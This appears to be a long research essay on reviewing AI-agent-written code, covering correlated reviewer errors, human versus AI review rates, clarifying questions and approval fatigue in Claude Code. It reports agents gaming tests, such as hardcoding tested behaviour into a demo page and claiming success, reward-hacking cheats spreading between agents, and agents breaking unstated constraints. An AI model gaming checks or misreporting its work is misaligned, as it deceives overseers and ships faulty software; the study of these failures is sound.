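An AI reviewer may miss a fault for the same reason that another agent created it. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 20% will get past both and the second reviewer adds nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between models' errors when they judged the same written claims. With that correlation, 8% of faults would get past both reviewers, twice as many as if their misses were unrelated but far fewer than the 20% that would get past one reviewer alone. The correlation may be higher when one model reviews another's work.

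Monperrus would use several reviewers, perhaps built on different models, and approve a change only if they all agree. Small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) show what this can and can't fix. Four AI tools, using models from three companies, each reviewed five faulty functions five times. One function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Claude declared the wrong values correct every time, but Gemini always caught the error, so requiring unanimous approval would have blocked the function. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and all four tools missed the error in all 20 reviews.

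Automatic tests that stated the rules caught every fault, but the person who wrote them knew where the faults were. In an earlier round, Claude found five textbook programming errors every time. The models therefore seem to miss mostly faults that take knowledge that is neither in the code nor common in their training data to spot, such as the fact that some customers have two $20 subscriptions.

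Using another company's model to review the work doesn't reliably help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. But this combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so that model may have been the better reviewer.

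*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment with 46 faults planted in three small services. Tests written by the agent that built each service caught 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests written by the same model, starting afresh without the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%, while those written by another company's model did no better than the builder's. Both experiments compared only a few models, but they suggest that a reviewer's ability and a fresh start can matter as much as who made the model.

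### Passing the tests and missing the purpose

Hidden tests make cheating harder, but an agent can still work to pass the tests instead of doing the job. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table as a library, a set of parts that other programmers can reuse. In 12 of 18 runs, the agent could run 222 tests and see which failed, but couldn't read their code. The tests had to run on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

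Eleven of those 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent had written some of the tested behavior directly into the demonstration page, while the matching part of the library was missing or unused. One agent reported success after putting everything in a single file with no library, which a person would have noticed from a glance at the list of files. In the six runs without access to the tests, agents built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 tests.

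This is a problem for any factory in which agents keep working until the scenarios pass. Even if agents never see a scenario, they learn something about it from each failure report, and over many rounds they can fit the code to it. *SpecBench* (2026) found that scores on tests that agents could see overstated how well the software met its specification, especially on longer tasks. A team could keep a second set of scenarios for the final decision and never send the results to the agents. It could also test directly whether the code serves its purpose. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library code, the demonstration page still passed its tests, which proved that the page wasn't using it.

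### How cheating spreads between agents

Factories use many agents that build on one another's work, so one agent's shortcut can become an example for the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

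Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, where the instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. These warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

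The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Behavior also varied by model. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

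Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and real projects may have fewer tests that can only be passed by cheating. The results don't show that human reviewers would stop cheats from spreading, because agents that can still see a cheat might be just as likely to copy it after a person rejects it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which supports StrongDM's practice. But a hidden scenario can be wrong too, and an agent told to continue until it passes needs a way to stop and report the error.

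### What nobody thought to write

Even an honest agent can deliver the wrong software if the specification is incomplete. Sion and April ask separately whether code meets its specification, whether the specification describes what people want, and whether it describes the world correctly. Tests based on the specification can answer only the first question. In the case of the customers with two subscriptions, the specification didn't match what the business wanted. If a bank reported timeouts in an unexpected way, the specification's assumptions about the world would be wrong.

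Agents can find some of these gaps. In Sion and April's experiment, agents that worked from the specification before seeing any code raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. But none asked whether an administrator may read other people's documents, an obvious question for a service that stores private files.

Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, describes how one developer works without reading code any more, though he says it isn't safe to stop. He has several models review each change, but writes the requirements himself and tries the finished software as a user would. He admits that all the reviewers can agree on the wrong thing if the requirements are wrong, and that he hasn't fully worked out how to keep the requirements right at the speed agents work.

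Supporters of human review could reply that code has to do something in every case, including those the specification doesn't cover, so reading it can reveal a forgotten case, such as the two subscriptions. An agent could instead list its choices in such cases in plain language for a person to check. That would be quicker than reading the code, but the list would omit any choice the agent didn't realize it had made.

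### Who can trust such software

Customers have to rely on the seller's account of how it checked the software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* examines StrongDM's method and finds that the law, buyers and contracts are unprepared for it. If agent-written access software fails, the blame might fall on the engineers who designed the software factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. The article argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. Its claim that no human wrote the tests goes too far, since it also describes StrongDM's engineers as curating the scenarios, which they could be asked to justify.

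The problem of disclosure is harder to dismiss. StrongDM could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against imitations of the customer's services, and that it scored above a threshold. The customer would have no standard for judging whether the score was high enough or whether the two sets of agents shared blind spots. Buyers rarely knew how carefully people had reviewed a product either, but they at least understood what a review involved.

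Sellers still use much the same disclaimers as when people wrote and read the code. The article suggests that a company confident enough to drop human review could offer a warranty based on its scenarios and scores. According to the article, no company is known to have done this. Insurers have no category for software that people haven't reviewed, and investors might see the warranty as an unnecessary liability.

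## How well people and AI reviewers catch mistakes

Buyers may have known what a human review involved, but few could have said how many faults it caught. All three views of human approval depend on that number. Requiring a person to read every change protects customers if people catch many of the faults that AI reviewers miss. If people catch almost none of those faults, the rule may still spread knowledge of the code, but it does little to keep faults out.

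### What reviewers caught before agents

Long before agents wrote code, some engineers at Microsoft doubted that code review was useful for finding bugs. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of reviewers' comments there pointed to a possible defect. At least half concerned maintainability, or how easy the code would be to work with later. Bacchelli and Bird had counted a similar share of comments about defects at the same company.

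These figures don't fully support the title. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the blog Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments that identify bugs isn't a detection rate. If a reviewer leaves 20 comments and three identify bugs, the reviewer caught every bug in a change that contained three, but only a tenth of them in a change that contained 30. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing how many bugs there were, either by planting them or by waiting to see which ones turn up later. Fagan's inspections had a high detection rate but were much slower than modern review.

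At Microsoft, code authors found only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer had never looked at that part of the code before. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the share was about 67%. Comments were also less useful on changes that touched 20 or more files.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

People also tend to get worse at spotting faults when faults are rare. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine for failures. Studies of attention had shown that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or weighs more information,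 the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

A code reviewer has an advantage over someone watching dials, because the reviewer has time to read a change twice. But the reviewer may have just as little reason to stay alert. A careful reader finds something most days if one change in five contains a serious bug, but can go weeks without finding anything if it's one in 200. Skimming would have produced the same result during those weeks. As agents make fewer mistakes, reviewers could therefore get worse at catching the ones that remain. Bainbridge's argument makes this likely, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for code.

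### Experiments with human reviewers

Few experiments have tested how well people catch known defects in AI-written code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants had a coding agent write single Python functions. They could find the defect in its code only by inspecting the code carefully, reasoning about the requirements or running extra tests. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students received AI-written code with small planted bugs, such as a changed operator or number. Neither setting resembles a professional reviewing an agent's change to a large codebase.

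Other experiments test whether people review code differently when they believe an AI was involved. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers took code written before modern AI tools existed, planted faults in it, and labeled parts of it as the work of a fictional AI. Eye tracking showed that reviewers spent more time on the labeled code but gave it the same scrutiny. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports that reviewers' ratings depended on the author's job title but not on whether the author had used AI. Telling reviewers that an agent wrote the code may therefore do little to make them more careful.

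The best indirect evidence is an older experiment on code not written by AI. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted one to seven problems in each of a set of small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews found 42% of the planted problems on average. The median developer review found 50%, with or without GPT-4's help.

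With the AI's help, the developers reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They concentrated on the lines that the AI had commented on, and found hardly any planted problems that it had missed. They didn't save time either, because they had to check the AI's comments against the code. Even when the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted problem, the developers took about as long as they did without help.

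About two thirds or more of the planted problems concerned things like duplicated code and misleading comments, so the 50% isn't a detection rate for bugs. The programs were also short, at 75 to 528 lines, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. The effect on attention is probably the more lasting result. An AI summary that highlights which parts of a change matter could have the same effect, though Tufano and colleagues didn't test summaries.

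Surveys are weaker evidence, since people can't report bugs they never noticed. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Nearly all (99.1%) had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though those who read more carefully said this happened less often. Their careful reading may explain the difference, but they may also do other things that prevent bugs.

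Evidence on time pressure is mostly of this kind too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of the developers who answered the question agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. As teams used more AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Busy teams therefore seem to let some changes through unread while others wait, which is a different problem from reading everything too quickly.

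### Changes that passed the tests but not the maintainers

Human reviewers object to many AI-written changes that pass their tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for fairness. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have refused roughly half of the passing changes, even after an adjustment for how strict they were.

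METR adjusted the maintainers' acceptance rates using 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. On that scale, the AI models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Before the adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI-written changes that passed the tests was only a third to a half.

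They refused changes for three main reasons:

- Core functionality: The change didn't fix the reported problem, or the fix had bugs of its own.
- Damage elsewhere: It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- Code quality: It worked but was too long, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

Only the first two are mistakes that matter to a customer. Many refusals were about quality, especially for GPT-5, which did much worse on quality than the recent Claude models. A verdict can also depend a lot on the reviewer. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, though they rated them on average as 90% of the way to being ready.

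The models are now old, ranging from a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Each agent had a single attempt, while a developer would normally get comments and revise. METR says it isn't claiming that the agents couldn't meet the maintainers' standards. The study is good evidence that passing tests isn't enough, but because no AI reviewer examined the changes, it can't show that a person has to do the missing check.

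### How many faults AI reviewers find

Researchers have tested AI reviewers more thoroughly than human ones, because it is easier to get an AI to review a thousand changes. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, had AI reviewers look for bugs that people had found in real projects. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *CR-Bench-v2* with 174 known defects. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures how many of the issues raised by human reviewers an AI also raises.

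In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written repairs to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Two of the researchers work for a company that develops an AI review gate.

| Test | What the AI had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs in public projects | 71.9% (best model) |
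| Shen and colleagues | Wrong repairs that had passed tests | 22% to 55% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers had raised | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Known defects in public projects | About 33% (best systems) |

The results differ partly because Pereira and colleagues tested older models that worked mainly from the changed lines, while the AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' test could explore the whole project. The wrong Django repairs were probably harder to catch because they had already passed one set of tests. A company therefore can't assume that any of these percentages applies to its own code.

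The stricter standard in the Django test may also have been too strict. Shen and colleagues used an AI model to check the labels. It judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the failing test checked for something that wasn't requested in the original bug report. For only six, it judged with confidence that the report required the tested behavior. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models, caught five of those six at its medium and high effort settings. That is encouraging, but six cases are too few to establish a rate.

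False alarms were less common than misses. Opus rejected two of the 35 correct repairs (6%), and in the worst result, the smaller Haiku model rejected seven (20%). Most of the false alarms described a real defect that the project's official repair also had. Yang and colleagues' test can't measure false alarms. The best model in that test made about six comments per change, only one of which could match the known bug, and a person would have to check whether the others were right.

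Among Django repairs that pass the usual tests, one in six is wrong. At that rate, about 83% of incoming repairs are correct before any review. If Opus at medium effort decided which to accept, about 91% of the accepted repairs would be correct. It would remove about half of the bad repairs, but a billing team would still want another check.

### What the companies report

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish more flattering numbers. Anthropic says its engineers mark less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. Since it introduced the tool, the share of its code changes that get substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The tool reports at least one finding on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, compared with 31% of those under 50 lines.

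None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer misses. One would also expect a low error rate from the design. Anthropic's product guide, *Code Review*, explains that a separate step checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves and filters out false positives. Such a filter can discard real bugs too. The count of incorrect findings also leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking them.

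Google's Gemini Code Assist, the commercial reviewer in Pereira and colleagues' test, found only 8.1% of the known defects, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that asked its developers only whether they liked the comments could easily overestimate how well the tool finds bugs.

Osmani also reports that an engineer ran four commercial review tools on 146 real changes. Of the 617 places in the code that the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. This may be a reason to use two different tools, as Osmani suggests, but the engineer counted comments, not confirmed bugs, and tools that raised mostly false alarms would also rarely agree.

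### What AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. In Yang and colleagues' test, leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Like people, they did worse on large changes.

The models had particular trouble with bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Only 22.8% of the bugs in Microsoft's private code were visible there, compared with 46.1% in public projects. The models also did worse on changes that were themselves bug fixes, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked and paid less attention to its other effects. The double-charge repair has both problems, because it is a bug fix and its worst fault depends on a fact about customers with two subscriptions that appears nowhere in the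 code.

An author's claims about the code can also mislead AI reviewers. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description of the change both described the intended behavior. The code didn't work that way, but every model approved the faulty part. An agent's confident description of its own work could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

AI reviewers sometimes identify a fault and approve the code anyway. In Shen and colleagues' study, the models approved wrong repairs 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made the repair wrong. The models may have treated the behavior that the repair got wrong as something the bug report didn't require, which is a judgment about what the software is for. A person could have caught many of these errors by reading the AI's comments, without reading any code.

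A correct implementation of the wrong requirement is even harder to catch, because the code, the tests and the description all agree. *FeatureArc* (2026) examines agents that build features in stages and check their own work. In 239 stages, the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, but the code failed hidden tests. In more than half of these cases, the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification, so its checks could repeat the mistake. A separate reviewer might notice the misreading if the specification is clear. If the specification itself is wrong, as with the two subscriptions, the reviewer sees nothing that contradicts the code.

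### How many faults get past both

Neither an AI reviewer nor a person is reliable alone, so a team needs to know how many defects each catches that the other misses. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 defects, of which an AI reviewer catches 60 and a person would catch 40. As with two AI reviewers, the number that both miss depends on how many of the person's 40 the AI also catches.

| Which defects the person catches | Caught among the AI's 40 misses | Left in the code |
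|---|---|---|
| Only ones the AI also caught | 0 | 40 |
| A mix unrelated to what the AI caught | 16 | 24 |
| Only ones the AI missed | 40 | 0 |

In the middle row, the misses are independent, so the person catches 40% of the AI's 40 misses. In the top row, the person catches none of them. The person's overall detection rate is the same in all three rows, so a team can't use it to judge whether human review is worth having. The team needs to know what share of the AI's misses the person would catch.

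Yang and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how many bugs get past both human reviewers and AI. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs in the study's collection before the code was merged, and people found the other half later. The best model caught 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second. So of every 100 bugs, the model missed about 28. Human reviewers had caught about 10 of those, and the other 18 got past both. If human and AI misses were independent, about 14 would have gotten past both.

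The estimate depends on that even split, which the researchers chose when they built the test. If human reviewers had caught only 30 of every 100 bugs, and the model's two rates stayed the same, people would have caught about 6 of the AI's 31 misses. Either way, human reviewers caught some of the bugs the AI missed, but a smaller share of those than of all bugs.

The two also differed in what they caught. The AI did better on severe bugs and reliability, while people did better on maintainability. Czerwonka and colleagues took reviewers' attention to maintainability as evidence that review was poor at its main job, but that attention looks more like a useful division of labor when an AI reviewer finds most of the bugs.

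Teams can also influence how often people and AI reviewers miss the same problems. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 found 42% of the planted problems and people working alone found 50%. If their findings had been independent, together they would have caught about 71%. When people read the AI's review first, they still found only 50%, because they looked where it had looked. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. That takes longer than checking the AI's list, but it gives reviewers a better chance of finding problems the AI missed.

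Human reviewers are therefore most useful for catching mistakes that an AI reviewer misses. For the double-charge repair, an AI reviewer can check whether the code handles a timeout, so the person's time is better spent asking which customers might have two payments of the same amount on the same day.

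## When agents stop to ask and when people step in

Before it wrote any code, the agent that repaired the double charge could have asked whether one customer can owe the same amount twice in a day. A colleague could have answered in a few seconds, and the answer would have ruled out the faulty repair. But an agent will ask such a question only if it notices that it is guessing.

### Five kinds of escalation

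An agent can pass a decision to a person in several ways. With the billing bug, it might send any of these:

- Clarifying question: Should the system charge again if the bank doesn't say whether the first payment went through?
- Choice between approaches: The system could look for an earlier payment before each retry, or the payment company could reject duplicates. Which does the developer want?
- Request for access: The agent needs a key for the payment company's test mode.
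- Request for approval: The agent wants to run a command that changes the table of invoices.
- Report of an obstacle: The test mode can't imitate a timeout, so the agent hasn't tested that case.

A developer can approve a command with one click, but may have to consult the finance team to answer a clarifying question. The agent's software can require approval before every command, whether or not the agent detects a problem, but it can't force the agent to ask a useful clarifying question, because only the agent can detect what information it lacks.

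### Weighing a question against a guess

A simple rule says that an agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of correcting the mistake later, and *c* is the cost of interrupting someone. Suppose an interruption costs 5 minutes. If a wrong guess would take 60 minutes to correct, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5/60, or about 8%. If the correction would take 2,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.25%. So an agent that is 95% sure how to word an error message should go ahead, while one that is 99% sure whether to charge a customer again should still ask.

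The rule assumes that the person knows the answer. If their answer would settle the matter only half the time, a question is worth half as much and the threshold doubles. It also assumes that someone can correct the mistake, but a deleted backup that had no copy can't be recovered, however long someone works on it. The value of *c* can also change, because three questions in one message take less time than three interruptions, and an agent can keep working on something else while it waits.

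Above all, the agent needs an accurate estimate of *p*, its chance of being wrong. Suppose it estimates 2% when the true figure is 20%. If a mistake wastes 60 minutes, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, but the agent calculates 1.2 and carries on. If a mistake wastes 2,000 minutes, the agent calculates 40 and asks. Even a very overconfident agent may therefore still ask when the stakes are high. But an agent that doesn't recognize it is guessing won't ask even then, because its estimate of *p* is effectively zero.

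Agents don't seem to weigh the stakes much either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gave agents the same operations to carry out on a contained development system and on a shared or live one, where a mistake would spread. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on the contained system and 64.0% on the shared or live one. They asked more when it was unclear which object the user meant, such as which of several old branches to delete. The paper suggests that a missing name, unlike danger alone, gives an agent a specific question to ask.

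Even then, agents often guessed badly. In runs where the agent acted, it chose a wrong object 9.6% of the time when the instruction named the object exactly and 75.1% of the time when the instruction was vaguest. At the higher error rate, asking a 5-minute question saves time on average if a mistake takes more than 7 minutes to fix. The models were small and are now old, and newer ones may judge the stakes better.

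### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of when agents stop to ask and when people interrupt them in real use. It divides Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

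People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. A beginner who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting that changes this.

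The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The figures cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five or more a day. People who use the agent that much may have been more willing to leave it alone from the start.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions by people and for the agent's own stops in 500,000 turns.

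| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
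| To ask for passwords, keys or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The most common reason for interrupting suggests that agents fail to ask some useful questions. If a developer interrupts to explain how the payment company reports timeouts, the agent could perhaps have asked. But the category also includes errors that no question would have prevented. Other people interrupted only because they already had what they needed.

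On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. The study's summary and some accounts of it, such as the one in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, instead say that Claude asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The detailed text says only that Claude asked more often than people interrupted it.

Asking more on harder tasks fits the rule if *p* is higher there, but it doesn't show that Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask about things it doesn't need to know. The study covers one company's product, privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, and the data ends in early 2026. Claude Code's default setting has also changed since then. To find out whether agents ask when they should, researchers have to know what information is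 missing, so they usually remove it themselves.

### What agents gain by asking

In such tests, researchers take a task with complete instructions, remove some of the facts, and give those facts to a simulated person whom the agent can question. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first interviews an AI playing the client, with no limit on the number of rounds. It then builds the software without further help, and passes only if the result meets every requirement tested.

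*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) made it harder for agents to know when to ask. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each contains three to five deliberate gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous word or two contradictory requirements. The agent must resolve all of them to complete the task, but most come to light only once it has started work.

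| Test | Model | Success without asking | Success when able to ask | Success with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks | GPT-5.4 | Near zero | 1.3% | 67.3% |

Asking made up for more than half of the loss caused by missing facts in Li and colleagues' test, but very little of it in Trinh and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues told the agents to ask and to cover critical details such as the software's inputs and outputs, while Trinh and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether they needed help. Trinh and colleagues also used older models.

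Scores in Trinh and colleagues' test were low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but it was also low, at 24% to 36% on the software tasks. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing gaps than at acting on them.

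Agents have improved since. On the test's current leaderboard, Scale Labs gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 65.32 and the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, a score of 79.67. Both scores are higher than the best results in April, which were 39.3% for success when models could ask questions and 57.5% for a combined measure of how many gaps a model resolved and how few questions it wasted. In Li and colleagues' test from October, GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models but failed 33 of the 100 jobs.

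An agent that gets an answer may not use it properly. Li and colleagues also quizzed each agent on what the client wanted. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that were hidden at first but that the client had since fully explained. Agents sometimes described a requirement correctly and then wrote code that didn't meet it. So a developer who answers a question about timeouts still has to check that the repair handles them.

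### Questions that waste people's time

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but people wouldn't want to work with it. In Trinh and colleagues' software tasks, between 44% and 74% of the agents' questions didn't match any planted gap, and the simulated person answered these with "irrelevant question." A real colleague might have found some of them reasonable, so the true share of wasted questions is probably lower.

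Agents can learn to ask fewer and better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) presents a model trained to prefer questions that affect the task and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate on vaguely described software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each question that asked about missing information and penalized it for each one that didn't. The model found more of the missing information with fewer wasted questions, and training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks.

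Models also have to recognize when they need no help. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that asking improved models' results on incomplete instructions by up to 74%, but that models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. A training method called *CLEAT* (2026) produced a model that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Other methods that asked about as often could be much worse at deciding whether to ask.

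A good planning interview at the start prevents many later interruptions. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. But some gaps become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. So a developer who answers 20 questions at the start and then leaves the agent alone for days may still come back to a wrong guess.

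### Rules the agent doesn't know about

Agents are least likely to ask about a missing constraint, such as a ban on opening certain files, because they can finish without it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and harnesses on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in all. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and manages its instructions. Each task came in a complete version and in versions with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint.

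With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of tasks, nearly always within the rules. They finished 13.8% when the researchers left out the goal. When the researchers left out the constraint instead, agents finished 77.5%, but every finished run violated that constraint. The completion rate alone would not have revealed these violations.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they substituted the same agent's result on the complete task. When the goal was missing, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, it rose only from zero to 3.2%, because so few agents had asked. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the answer would supply all the missing information.

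It may be unfair to blame the agent for breaking a rule that nobody mentioned, since a new employee wouldn't ask about every file they opened. Supervisors should therefore put limits in writing, even if they leave some details of the goal for the agent to ask about. The specification for the billing repair should require test mode, for example, because an agent could charge a real card without getting stuck, and so without stopping to ask.

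Whether an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software around the model. Huang and colleagues tested agents in four harnesses and found that, when instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of them and 26.6% in the fourth. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* similarly reports that one OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in another harness, and suggests that the difference depends on whether the harness has a tool for asking the user. A company could therefore get the same model to ask more often by changing the harness.

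### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Approval prompts don't rely on the agent's judgment, but they work only if a person reads them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and that answering so many leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the company put the approval rate at 97%.

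A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, which makes fatigue a more likely explanation for the high approval rate on commands. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the comparison doesn't establish that fatigue is the cause.

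Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. That may explain part of the low overall figure. It less easily explains why refusals fell as the prompts added up, although people who got through more prompts may also have been quicker to click. Under the rule for asking, the downside of a needless prompt includes both the few seconds it takes to answer and the lower chance that the next prompt gets a proper look.

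Many people had already stopped relying on permission prompts. As of mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### How auto mode replaces the prompts

Claude Code's automatic mode uses a classifier for most approvals. The agent can read files and edit the project's own code without a check, since the team can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter errs toward blocking, and a slower check then re-examines the actions it flagged.

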